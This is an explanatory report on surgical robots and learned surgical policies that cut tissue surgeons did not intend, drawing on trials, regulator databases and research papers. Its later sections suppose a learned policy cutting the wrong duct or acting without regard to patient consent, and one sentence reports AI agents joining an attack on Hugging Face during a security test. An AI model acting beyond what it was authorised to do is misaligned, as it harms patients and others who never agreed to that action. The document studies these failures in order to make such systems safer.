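The most worrying evidence about ROBODOC comes from a randomised trial by Honl and colleagues, who assigned 80 patients to a conventional hip replacement and 74 to the robot. In 13 of the 74 robotic operations, the system failed and the surgeon had to finish by hand. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty*, a review that includes the trial, reports 11 dislocated hips (18%) in the robotic group and three (4%) in the conventional group. Nine robotic patients (15%) needed a second operation on the implant, compared with two conventional patients (3%), both because of an infection. The robotic percentages fit a group of 61, so they appear to leave out the 13 patients whose surgeons finished by hand.

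A dislocation does not show that the robot cut outside its plan, because the joint can be unstable even when the cavity was milled exactly as planned. For instance, the implant's angle may suit the patient badly, or the muscles around the hip may be weak. Muscle may also have been damaged, since the surgeon has to make room for a bulky cutter. The numbers are evidence that a good operation takes more than an accurate cavity in the bone, but they are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

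Other surgeons had better results. An early German series of 900 ROBODOC hip replacements had no recorded fractures of the thigh bone during surgery. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that in the first 100 knee replacements, in Frankfurt, the leg's alignment matched the plan exactly in 97 patients and to within one degree in the other three. Technical problems forced the surgeon to finish five operations by hand. Neither series had a randomised comparison, and the Frankfurt figures come from a single clinic.

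*Results of total hip replacement using the Robodoc surgical assistant system* (Schulz, Seide and colleagues, 2007) comes closest to recording unauthorised tissue removal. Among 97 hip replacements, the milling device damaged the rim of the hip socket in one patient and cut a defect into the greater trochanter, a bony knob at the top of the thigh bone, in another. Two further patients had cracks in the thigh bone that needed wire. Overall, the complications were comparable to those of conventional surgery. The tool was meant to hollow out the thigh bone, so the damage to the socket rim can hardly count as part of the approved cut. Two such cases are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that the cutter can stray even when the bone is stiff and the plan has been checked.

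Surgeons sometimes have to give up on the robot during an operation. *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty* lists a 2011 study by Chun and colleagues with 22 abandoned ROBODOC knee replacements. In 12 of them, the surgeon stopped before the robot had touched the bone. In the other ten, milling had already begun, so the surgeon had to finish the robot's cut by hand. Stopping was probably the safe choice in many of these cases, but a hospital can rely on it only if the surgeon can do the operation without the robot. All these studies concern older versions of the system, and their results may not carry over to its successors. The FDA authorised ROBODOC only in 2008, according to *Current concepts in robotic total hip arthroplasty*.

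### Cuts beyond Mako's boundary

Mako's main safeguard is a boundary, so reports of cuts beyond it are the most direct evidence on whether the safeguard works. Rowe and Rowe searched the Australian regulator's database for reports on joint-replacement robots from July 2012 to December 2025. They found 140, of which 45 concerned Mako. Nine of those described cuts beyond the planned limits even though the boundary was switched on. In the example they give, the cuts were 1.5 to 3 mm deeper than intended, after which the team had to restart the system during the operation. Another six Mako reports concerned registration or setup.

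Graefe and colleagues found similar events in the American reports, analysing 521 on robotic hip replacement. In 18, the reamer, a round cutter that hollows out the hip socket, had run outside the boundary, and surgeons abandoned the robot in at least six of these cases. In another 11, the reamer had gone too far into the inner or rear wall of the socket. The inner wall matters most because the pelvic organs and large blood vessels lie behind it. The study covers every make of hip robot, so some of these events may not involve Mako.

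Neither study establishes how often this happens. Rowe and Rowe note that Australian hospitals carried out 28,008 robotic operations on bones, joints and muscles in 2023–24, but they rightly don't use that figure to calculate a rate, because it covers all brands and only one year. Manufacturers and suppliers submitted 137 of the 140 reports, so a cut that a surgeon noticed and dealt with quietly would probably not be among them.

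Some cuts of this kind would occur even if every machine worked as designed. In the worked example with $d = 3f$, random error alone would make a cut at least 1.5 mm too deep about 1 time in 20 and at least 3 mm too deep about 1 time in 2,000. A saw blade can also bend against hard bone, so its tip is not where the arm's sensors indicate. But a system that needs a restart has probably developed a fault. The short descriptions in the database rarely show which of these happened.

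Whether a cut 2 mm too deep is an unauthorised removal depends on the tolerance that the surgeon approved. In a knee, the surgeon can often compensate for a little lost bone with a thicker plastic insert. The same error is more serious at the back of the knee, where a major artery runs close to the bone.

The official categories in these databases are a poor guide to such events. Of the 46 Australian reports on ROSA, a knee robot from Zimmer Biomet, only nine carried the code for an output problem. Rowe and Rowe read the descriptions and found 27, spread over eight codes, in which the cut differed from the plan. In one, the plan was to remove 9.5 mm of bone, but the surgeon measured 13 mm.

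None of this shows that patients are worse off with a robot. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Howell and colleagues of more than 16,000 matched patients. Hospitals readmitted 0.09% of those who had robot-assisted surgery for a dislocated hip, compared with 0.39% of the others. Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. For example, surgeons who use robots may also operate more often. Still, the result differs greatly from that of the ROBODOC trial. A robot could well improve the average operation but, on rare occasions, cut where no surgeon would have.

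### AquaBeam's outline

AquaBeam has the best clinical evidence of the three machines. Triantafyllou and colleagues reviewed 47 studies, including WATER, a randomised trial that compared AquaBeam with the standard operation. In that operation, the surgeon cuts away the prostate from inside with an electrically heated loop. In WATER, 26% of AquaBeam patients had a complication that the trial counted, compared with 42% after the standard operation. Almost all of the difference came from lasting but less severe problems, mainly with ejaculation. More serious events occurred at similar rates, 20% and 23%.

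Bleeding is the most common serious problem, because a jet of cold water, unlike heat, does not seal blood vessels. In WATER II, a study of 101 men with large prostates, six needed a transfusion around the time of the operation. *A systematic review and meta‐analysis on the safety and efficacy of Aquablation* gives an average transfusion rate of 2.5% across studies, and 1.5% where surgeons sealed the bleeding points at the neck of the bladder with heat. Most of this bleeding is a complication of an authorised act, since it comes from tissue the surgeon meant to cut.

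No surgeon would draw the outline through the rectum, which lies directly behind the prostate. *First Multi-Center All-Comers Study for the Aquablation Procedure* reports that one of 178 patients had a hole in the rectum and needed a temporary colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties. *Aquablation/AquaBeam Waterjet Therapy for Benign Prostatic Hyperplasia*, a 2026 study of Italian patients, also mentions rectal injury as a rare event. The jet is not necessarily the cause, because the ultrasound probe is in the rectum throughout the operation and can injure the wall by itself. If the jet did cause the hole, it either left the outline or followed one that was in the wrong place, and the published count is not enough to tell which.

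AquaBeam can also remove too little tissue. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a series of 330 men, ten of whom later needed the standard operation because tissue remained at the front of the prostate. Leaving tissue behind can have some of the same causes as unauthorised removal, such as an outline in the wrong place or a prostate that moved.

Complication rates measure only indirectly how well the jet keeps to the outline. A jet could stray 3 mm into tissue that can be lost without harm, and a study that counts only complications would not detect it. AquaBeam patients usually keep normal ejaculation, which suggests that the jet generally spares the ducts the surgeon leaves outside the outline, but the absence of heat would also protect those ducts. A direct test would compare the outline on the screen with the cavity the jet leaves.

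### TruDi and the position of the instrument

A system that gets a position wrong can also harm a patient when a surgeon does all the cutting. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows the surgeon on a screen where the tip of the instrument is inside the patient's head. The sinuses lie close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, so an error of a few millimetres can be disastrous.

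In February 2026, Reuters published an investigation of the system, available in full as Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. In the system's first three years or so on the market, before that change, the FDA had received seven unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, and in most cases the system had allegedly shown the instrument in the wrong place. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

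Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph says that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon during an operation in June 2022. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records show he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014, operated on Donna Fernihough in May 2023. Her suit alleges that the company rushed the new software to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of it. Reuters could not verify these claims, and a court order keeps the supporting records confidential.

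The companies reject the allegations. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it.

Integra is right about what a single report can prove, but its answer does not explain the rise from eight reports in about three years to at least 100 in about four. The rise is a good reason to investigate, though it does not show that the AI was the cause. Nobody has published the number of operations before and after the change, and surgeons may have reported more readily once they knew the product contained new software.

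The cause could also be poor registration, a bad match between the scan and the patient's head, which would put the instrument in the wrong place on the screen with or without AI. Acclarent says the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. Showing an instrument's position is a different task, and navigation systems did it by registration long before they contained any machine learning. To separate the two explanations, an investigator would need the registration data and the software's output from the operation, and an adverse event report usually contains neither.

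The courts have not yet answered the question. Before she sued, Ralph asked a Texas court to make Acclarent give evidence and hand over documents so that she could investigate a possible claim. The trial judge agreed, but in June 2024 the Court of Appeals ruled against her, holding that the judge's order was an abuse of discretion (Walker, 2024). *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (eDiscovery Today, 2024) describes a dispute about what a patient may demand before filing a lawsuit, so the ruling does not bear on whether TruDi showed the instrument in the wrong place. Both lawsuits were still under way when Reuters published its investigation.

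## Learned systems that choose the next movement

An outline like AquaBeam's would be hard to use on a gallbladder, which moves as the instruments pull on it. STAR, the robot that joins pieces of bowel, tracks moving tissue by using a camera to detect fluorescent markers on it, and its software plans the stitches on a three-dimensional image of the surface. According to The Robot Report's *Johns Hopkins teaches robot to perform a gallbladder removal* (2025), STAR first operated on a live animal, a pig, in 2022, but in a highly controlled setting and to a predetermined plan. SRT-H, a learned policy from the same laboratory, uses neither markers nor a plan of the cut, so it can cut in the wrong place if it misinterprets a camera image.

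### How SRT-H turns images into movement

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, divided the control of a da Vinci robot between two trained models. A high-level policy produces an instruction in words, and a low-level policy turns the instruction into motion:

$(g_t, c_t, f_t) = \pi_{\text{high}}(o_{t-4}, \ldots, o_t)$

$a_t = \pi_{\text{low}}(o_t, w_t, \ell_t), \qquad \ell_t = c_t \text{ if } f_t = 1, \text{ otherwise } \ell_t = g_t$

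The images $o_{t-4}$ to $o_t$ are the five most recent from the main camera, and $w_t$ is the set of images from two small cameras on the instruments. The instruction $g_t$ is the next step of the operation, for example "place second clip on left tube", and $c_t$ is a correction, such as "move right arm to the right". The flag $f_t$ determines whether the low-level policy receives $g_t$ or $c_t$ as its instruction $\ell_t$. The policy outputs $a_t$, a short sequence of movements.

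According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, the high-level policy issues a new instruction every three seconds, and the low-level policy generates about two seconds of motion at a time. If the high-level policy detects that the clip applier has drifted to one side of the duct, it sets the flag to 1, and the low-level policy receives only the correction. Once the applier is back in line, the flag returns to 0 and the robot resumes placing the clip. A person can also correct the robot aloud, with a phrase such as "move the left arm a bit to the left".

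*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the public training data, which consist of about 18,000 short demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, roughly 20 hours in all. Two research assistants without a clinical role made the recordings after a surgical resident trained them, although news reports said that the robot had learned from surgeons. In about 5,000 demonstrations, the assistants deliberately started from a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and showed how to recover. The high-level policy's corrections come from these recordings.

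### Eight gallbladders

The test had 17 steps. The robot grasped the neck of the gallbladder, put three clips on the left tube and cut it, then did the same to the right tube. The arm returned to its starting position after every clip and cut, and each return counted as a step. SRT-H completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders that were not in its training data. Nobody had to intervene, though people loaded the clips and swapped the clip applier for the scissors while the robot paused. The robot moved less than an expert surgeon, and more smoothly, but took about 41% longer.

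The robot did only part of the operation, although ZME Science quotes one of the team as saying that this was "really a full procedure". It did not separate the gallbladder from the liver or do the dissection that makes the duct and artery visible. In the recordings that Hansen and colleagues describe, people had already cleared away the tissue until both tubes stood apart, and a third robotic arm then held the gallbladder still in a nearly vertical position. Much of the work of identifying the anatomy was therefore done before the policy took control.

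The organs were also easier to operate on than those of many patients. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of them from the data because the artery crossed the duct or branched. They don't say whether they selected the eight test organs in the same way, but if so, the result is not evidence of how the robot would perform in patients with such anatomy. A clamp closed the open end of the cystic duct to keep bile in, which suggests that the duct no longer led into an intact common bile duct. If that was also true in the test, the robot had little opportunity to cut the common bile duct, the most feared mistake in this operation.

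Kim and colleagues made the task harder by changing the robot's starting position and pouring on red dye to imitate blood, which had not appeared in the training images. The robot coped with both changes, but it didn't have to deal with real bleeding, breathing or smoke.

A video on the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), shows the clip applier reaching for the duct and the artery at once before the high-level policy redirects it to one of them. The success rate does not reflect this error, from which the system recovered as its designers intended. But the low-level policy had selected the wrong target on a clean organ with only two tubes. If the correction had come after the clip closed, the robot would have clipped the artery together with the duct.

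### What eight successes can prove

Eight successes out of eight is a success rate of 100%, but it does not follow that the robot never fails. Let $p$ be the true chance of failure on a gallbladder of this kind. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ were 31%, a run of eight successes would still happen about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate compatible with $n$ successes and no failures is

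$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$

where the approximation is good once $n$ is above about 30.

| Operations without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% |

Human surgeons cause a major bile duct injury in about 0.15% to 0.36% of keyhole gallbladder removals, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026). To show that a robot's rate is below 0.3%, researchers would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury, or about 1,600 in total if one injury occurred. These figures hold only if the test cases resemble later patients, so testing on 1,000 organs chosen for their clear anatomy would not be enough.

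The number of steps adds to the difficulty. If each of the 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds 84% of the time ($0.99^{17}$). A robot that unreliable would still complete eight organs in a row about one time in four. For the whole sequence to fail only 0.3% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 5,700 attempts.

If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten failed steps, the 17-step sequence succeeds 98% of the time instead of 84%. This is a good reason to build a system that corrects itself, as Kim and colleagues did. However, while 15 of the steps are grasps, clips and returns, which the robot can often repeat, the other two are cuts, and a cut through the wrong duct cannot be undone.

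### Appendix removal in live rabbits

The rabbit study, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, put a learned policy in control of a cutting instrument inside living animals. Surgeons first operated by hand on four rabbits, using ordinary keyhole instruments with small sensors on the shafts. The sensors recorded how deep each instrument went, how it turned and when its jaws closed. After discarding faulty recordings, the researchers had 849 demonstrations, 135 minutes in total, which they used to train a diffusion policy. This type of model starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes into a short sequence of movements.

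They then tested the policy on four other rabbits in a single day. In each animal, the surgeon placed the instruments, checked their positions and handed control to the policy, and could take it back at any moment. One arm had to grasp and lift the appendix while the other approached and cut it with electric current.

The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time, without the surgeon touching the instruments. In the fourth, the left arm was in an awkward position at hand-over, and a joint-limit check stopped it before the policy could act, so the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no obvious abnormality. Because the fourth case was a controller fault, the policy itself succeeded in three out of three attempts, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

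The results do not include the distance between the cut and the line where the surgeon would have cut, which matters for unauthorised removal. The researchers report that the cutting jaws were closed whenever the current was on, and that the instruments never strained more than 0.84 mm against their entry points, but neither finding measures that distance. Good recovery does not show that the cut was accurate either, because a rabbit can recover well from a cut several millimetres out of place.

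### When the robot has the wrong phase

The rabbit policy's input covered only a fifth of a second, too little to show how far the operation had progressed. The policy therefore also needed the surgical phase as an input: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the cut or cutting. The researchers had built a separate program to work out the phase from the video, but in the live animals the surgeon supplied it by pressing a key, so the policy did not rely on the program. The program's output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of the control steps, about what picking one of the four phases at random would achieve on average.

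An earlier test on a rabbit cadaver suggests what could have happened otherwise. The program could only move forward through the phases, and it jumped to the last one, the cut, within a median of 10.6 seconds. A policy that receives "cut" while the instrument is still approaching may close the jaws and request current on whatever tissue is there. A robot could then make the premature cut described earlier, before the surgeon has confirmed the anatomy. In the rabbits, current could flow only if the operator also permitted it through an interlock.

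A wrong phase also leads to wrong movements. In simulation, the policy reached the appendix and closed the instrument's jaws on the tissue without a safety violation in 81% of runs when it received the correct phase. The rate fell to 25% when a program trained on video of the demonstrations supplied the phase.

SRT-H's high-level policy selects the next step, so a person doesn't have to press a key. It chose the right step 97% of the time and the right correction flag 95% of the time. At one instruction every three seconds, a five-minute run would contain about 100 decisions, with about three wrong steps and five wrong flags. Many of these errors are probably harmless, since even moving on a second too early counts as an error, and the eight successes support this interpretation. An error just before a cut would be more serious, but average accuracy gives it the same weight as any other.

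### How small errors accumulate

Researchers usually check an imitation policy by giving it recorded images and comparing its output with what the person did next. This test does not show how the policy copes with the effects of its own errors, because every recorded image follows from a competent person's movements. When the policy controls the robot, its own movements determine the next image. After a small error, the camera shows a scene slightly unlike those in the training data, and the policy is more likely to make another error there.

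A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose an operation has $T$ movements and the policy makes a first error with a small probability $\varepsilon$ at each of them. If the policy can always carry on normally afterwards, the expected number of wrong movements is $\varepsilon T$. If an error instead leaves it lost for the rest of the operation, an error at movement $t$ spoils all the $T - t$ movements that follow, and the expected number is roughly

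$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon (T - t) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$

With 100 movements and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the expected number of errors rises from 0.1 to about 5. Real policies fall between these extremes, and SRT-H's recovery demonstrations are meant to bring it closer to the lower figure.

The rabbit study shows how misleading the recorded test can be. The researchers compared 31 designs in simulation, running each one 16 times. In one comparison, they varied how many layers, called blocks, of a ready-made image-recognition model the surgical training could change. They counted a violation when the instrument's shaft strayed more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body, which happens when a policy pushes too hard or drives the instrument into something.

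| Blocks that training could change | Prediction error on recordings | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.148 | 19% |
| 2 | 0.146 | 19% |
| 3 | 0.143 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.142 | 69% |

Prediction error fell with each added block, but violations rose from one run in 16 to 11 in 16. Anyone choosing by prediction error would have picked the most dangerous of the five designs. The violations were not wrong cuts, and the simulated tissue was an approximation. The design the researchers chose had violations in 19% of simulated runs but none on the cadaver or in the live rabbits. Still, the comparison is strong evidence against approving a cutting policy based on recordings alone.

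A low violation rate can also be misleading. One large model, GR00T-H, had violations in only 12% of runs, but it never closed the robot's jaws on the tissue, so the low rate doesn't show that it can handle tissue safely.

Policies can also learn the wrong pattern from a demonstration. When the policy's input included the current opening of the jaws, the policy learned that closed jaws should go on closing, so the researchers left that information out. In the recordings this pattern is nearly always true, since a surgeon who has started to close the jaws usually finishes. In an operation, a policy that had learned it would keep the jaws closed even if they had closed on the wrong tissue by accident.

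### Unfamiliar tissue

Collecting demonstrations on real organs is slow, so researchers often use artificial ones, called phantoms. *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly a policy can do when it moves from a phantom to real tissue. The robot had to cut a duct or artery on which people had already placed three clips. The researchers trained three kinds of policy on 700 phantom demonstrations, then trained them again on the same demonstrations plus 700 videos of cuts on pig tissue. They tested every version 20 times in each setting. In the "abnormal" pig organs, the duct and artery had swapped places or people had not fully cleared the tissue around them.

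| Policy | Training | Phantom | Normal pig tissue | Abnormal pig tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, a standard imitation policy | Phantom only | 80% | 15% | 15% |
| ACT | With video | 85% | 70% | 50% |
| π0, built on a general robot model | Phantom only | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| π0 | With video | 65% | 35% | 20% |
| GR00T-H, built on a model for medical robots | Phantom only | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| GR00T-H | With video | 70% | 55% | 50% |

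The phantom results did not predict how sharply performance would fall on real tissue. In a related needle-pickup test, doubling the number of demonstrations on an artificial pad made the results on animal tissue slightly worse. The videos helped a great deal, even though the researchers' estimates of the scissors' position from the images were off by 9.5 mm on average.

Chen and colleagues also counted runs as failures if they took longer than 40 seconds or if a person stopped them because the robot seemed about to damage something, so a failure doesn't always mean a wrong cut. But they observed that policies trained only on the phantom sometimes approached the wrong tube, and that this happened less often after training with the videos. With 20 attempts per setting, ACT's drop from 14 successes on normal tissue to 10 on abnormal tissue could be chance, but chance is not a plausible explanation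 for its rise from 3 to 14 on normal tissue.

The rabbit study supports the same conclusion. Training on cadavers before live animals brought no benefit once all the live recordings were included, and the researchers concluded that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue. For human patients, the most useful demonstrations would come from human operations, including the inflamed and unusual cases in which a mistake is most likely, but these demonstrations are the hardest to collect.

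### How surgeons mistake the duct

Human surgeons have the same problem with unusual anatomy, and their mistakes are better documented. Way, Stewart and colleagues (2003), in *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries*, analysed 252 injuries from keyhole gallbladder removals, using operation notes, X-rays and 22 videotapes. They attributed 97% of the injuries to a visual illusion and 3% to poor technical skill. In 61% of the 252 cases, the surgeon deliberately cut the common bile duct, believing it was the cystic duct.

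The illusion begins when tissue holds the neck of the gallbladder against the common bile duct and hides the cystic duct behind it. When the surgeon pulls on the gallbladder, the common duct becomes prominent and seems to run straight into it, as the cystic duct should. In six of the videotapes, the surgeon pulled towards the patient's head, which lined up the two ducts and strengthened the illusion. Clearing away more tissue strengthened it further, because the freed duct then moved with the gallbladder.

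Once surgeons had made this mistake, they tended to interpret later evidence to fit it. They mistook a further duct for a harmless extra one, and often mistook the artery to the right side of the liver for the cystic artery. In 75% of the cases, they finished the operation without suspecting an injury. Of 43 routine X-rays of the ducts that were taken during surgery and showed the injury, surgeons read only nine correctly.

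The 97% figure depends partly on a broad definition of misperception. Way and colleagues included cases in which a surgeon damaged a hidden duct while believing it was a safe distance away, which others might call careless dissection. Other doctors had referred the patients they studied, so the percentages describe serious injuries, not gallbladder operations in general. The videotapes are still persuasive because they show neat, competent work on the wrong duct.

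A learned policy would be exposed to much the same illusion. It uses a similar camera image and has no sense of touch. Way and colleagues consider the loss of touch the most important reason why keyhole surgery encourages the mistake. SRT-H might have one advantage, because its high-level policy uses only the last five images and so cannot retain an earlier identification of the ducts. For the same reason, it cannot combine several small signs of a mistake spread over ten minutes.

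Separate programs that label the anatomy on the screen might help both surgeons and robots. Cosma and colleagues examined 39 reports on such programs and found that 24 went no further than testing on stored images or validation within the original data. None of the 39 showed a reduction in bile duct injuries. The labels used for training are also uncertain, since surgeons often disagree about whether an image shows the anatomy clearly enough to cut.

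### From a wrong duct to a cut

No published experiment has recorded a learned policy cutting a common bile duct by mistake, but SRT-H's design could let it happen. Suppose a patient has an inflamed gallbladder, and the surgeon clears the tissue and hands over to the robot. The camera shows two tubes at the neck of the gallbladder. The right one is the artery, and the left one is the common bile duct. The cystic duct is hidden behind the gallbladder.

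The high-level policy receives five images that look much like the start of thousands of demonstrations, and issues the instruction to place the first clip on the left tube. It has no instruction for checking whether that tube is the cystic duct. The low-level policy accurately guides the clip applier to the left tube. The correction flag stays at 0 because the recovery demonstrations were about badly positioned instruments, and the clip applier is correctly positioned on the tube it was sent to, even though that tube is the wrong duct.

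If a clip does not reach all the way across the duct, the duct may be the common bile duct, which is usually wider than the cystic duct. This happened in Way and colleagues' videotapes. A surgeon might stop to find out why the clip is too short. SRT-H's high-level policy can command only a small movement, so the robot would probably adjust the clip applier and try again. The robot then places three clips, a person swaps in the scissors, and the robot cuts.

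It then moves on to the tube on the right. If that is the artery to the right side of the liver, the patient loses a second structure because of the same mistake. In the injuries that Way and colleagues describe, the surgeon also removed a piece of the common duct, which the patient had not agreed to lose, along with the gallbladder. The robot would record 17 steps completed without a correction.

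### Instructions and permission

SRT-H's instructions refer to a "left tube" and a "right tube" by their positions in the image. Hansen and colleagues say only that the left tube is typically the cystic duct. If the duct and artery are reversed, as in some of Chen and colleagues' abnormal organs, a robot told to "cut the left tube" cuts the artery. This may do little harm in a complete gallbladder removal, since both tubes have to be clipped and cut anyway. It matters if the surgeon has confirmed only the duct and wants the robot to stop after cutting it.

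Spoken corrections can go wrong in a similar way. "A bit to the left" could mean the left of the screen or the patient's left, and "a bit" might be one millimetre or five. The high-level policy also has to choose each correction from 18 kinds of movement, and it chose the right one only 70% of the time. A wrong choice usually causes a delay of a few seconds, because a new instruction follows, but moving a few millimetres in the wrong direction beside an artery could do more harm.

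SRT-H's high-level policy learned only the steps and corrections for one part of one operation. A general-purpose language model in its place could produce an instruction that nobody had foreseen, such as to take a sample of a suspicious lump. Outside surgery, AI agents have already exceeded their authorised scope. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security test.

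Even a policy that identifies every structure correctly has no representation of what the patient has agreed to unless someone adds one. Given the same images and instruction, it would make the same movements whether the patient had agreed to gallbladder removal or only to an inspection.

The training data make this worse, because they contain no examples of a person holding back for lack of permission. The research assistants often stopped short of cutting, leaving the scissors partly open around the tube, but only so that they could reuse the organ. Hansen and colleagues then altered the recorded movements so that the scissors appeared to close. This was sensible for teaching a robot to cut, but it meant that recordings in which a person had stopped short became examples of cutting.

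Engineers could add permission as another input, $q_t$, so that the policy becomes $a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t, x_t, q_t)$, with $q_t = 1$ when the cut is authorised and 0 when it isn't. This would achieve little if $q_t$ were 1 in every demonstration, because the policy would have no examples linking 0 with stopping. Researchers would also need recordings of the same scenes in which permission is withheld and the person stops. Even then, the policy would only usually stop, and somebody would have to measure its error rate. The rabbit policy gives an idea of the error rates that researchers currently accept. On recordings held back from training, it wrongly requested electric current at a rate of 1.9%, and the researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 5%. A surgeon would not be allowed to cut without permission that often, so permission is better enforced by a separate mechanism that can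 block the policy's output.

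## Faults and interference between command and instrument

A command passes through software, communication links, motors and cables between the controller and the blades. A fault in any of them can make the instrument cut the wrong tissue, even if the plan and the decision were right. A mechanism that blocks unauthorised commands cannot prevent this, because nobody commanded the cut.

### From the command to the tip

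*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes in detail the command path of RAVEN II, a research robot with publicly available software. A surgeon's console sends the desired positions of the instruments over a network. Every millisecond, the control software calculates the current each motor needs. The motors pull on cables that move the joints, and a separate safety controller operates the brakes. In an autonomous robot, a plan or a learned policy replaces the console, but the rest of the path can stay the same.

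The control software and the safety controller each store the robot's current state, such as "emergency stop", "pedal up" or "pedal down". If the software restarts in the wrong state, the two records can disagree. For example, the safety controller may be in "pedal down", with the brakes released, while the software is in "pedal up", a state in which the arm should not move.

Delay is a danger mainly when the surgeon is far away. The instrument keeps moving while the image travels to the surgeon and the command to stop travels back. At 20 mm per second, it moves 6 mm during a total delay of 0.3 seconds. Kelly (2026), in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?*, writes that device companies are preparing for operations by surgeons who are often hundreds of miles from the patient. An autonomous robot beside the table avoids the long connection, but its information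 can still be out of date. If SRT-H completed one of its two-second sequences of movement before processing a new image, the last movement would depend on where the tissue had been two seconds earlier.

Messages can also get lost or altered. Losing one position message hardly matters because another follows at once, but an altered one can make the arm jump. If a communication link in the da Vinci fails too often, the system stops using it. Alemzadeh and colleagues cite a 2012 report in which this error occurred several times about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation. The surgeon could no longer control the arms, and the team switched to open surgery.

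To detect sensor drift, the da Vinci measures the angle of a joint with two sensors and stops if they disagree too much. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) lists the error codes in reports to the FDA, and the codes for this disagreement occur more than 200 times, far more often than any others. Comparing the sensors does not reveal a worn cable between the joint and the instrument's tip if both sensors measure the joint correctly.

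Cables can cause an error without breaking. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings of a robot that worked for six hours under a 500 g load. By the end, ordinary cable stretch had made the reported angle of one joint wrong by 0.8 degrees. For a tip 100 mm from the joint, that is an error of 1.4 mm, more than the 1 mm the researchers treat as the clinical limit. An hour at the same rate would add only about 0.2 mm, so the drift matters most in long operations or if nobody recalibrates the robot between operations. A learned policy with a camera might correct such an error, as a surgeon would, but any forbidden region that depended on the joint angles would be wrong by the same amount.

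At the instrument, electric current can escape through a hole in the insulating cover and burn tissue that the tip never touched. Mechanical parts at the tip can also fail. Fierce Biotech's *Intuitive recalls surgical stapler reloads following patient death* reports that in March 2026 Intuitive told surgeons to stop using one type of cartridge for a da Vinci stapler, which is meant to seal and cut blood vessels. The cartridge could leave the row of staples incomplete, so that the stapler cut a vessel without fully closing it. By late February, the company knew of one death and four serious injuries. If the surgeon had chosen the right vessel, the cut was authorised and the bleeding was a complication.

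### Fourteen years of FDA reports

The best-known count of such faults is in the journal version of *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). It covers reports from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons controlled nearly all the machines. The researchers wrote a program that searched more than 2.9 million MAUDE records for the names of surgical robots and their makers, removed duplicates, and sorted the remaining reports by words describing injuries, operations and malfunctions. They then checked the results by hand.

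They found 10,624 reports, 98% of them from manufacturers and distributors. The senders classified 144 as deaths, 1,391 as injuries and 8,061 as malfunctions, and the remaining 1,028 had another label or none. Another 160 reports described an injury but were not classified as injuries. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period.

| What went wrong | Reports | Share of all reports | Labelled injury | Labelled death |
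|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnt or broken pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 14.7% | 119 | 1 |
| Sparks or charring, or damage to the insulating cover | 1,111 | 10.5% | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 10.1% | 52 | 2 |
| System error | 536 | 5.0% | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred image | 275 | 2.6% | 18 | 0 |

The categories overlap because one report can describe several faults. The paper puts unintended operation at 8.6% in the abstract but 10.1% in the text and table. Both figures include instruments that would not open or close and instruments that the system did not recognise, so neither is the share of robots that moved by themselves. Stray current led to more reported injuries than unintended operation did, although it gets less attention in discussions of out-of-control robots.

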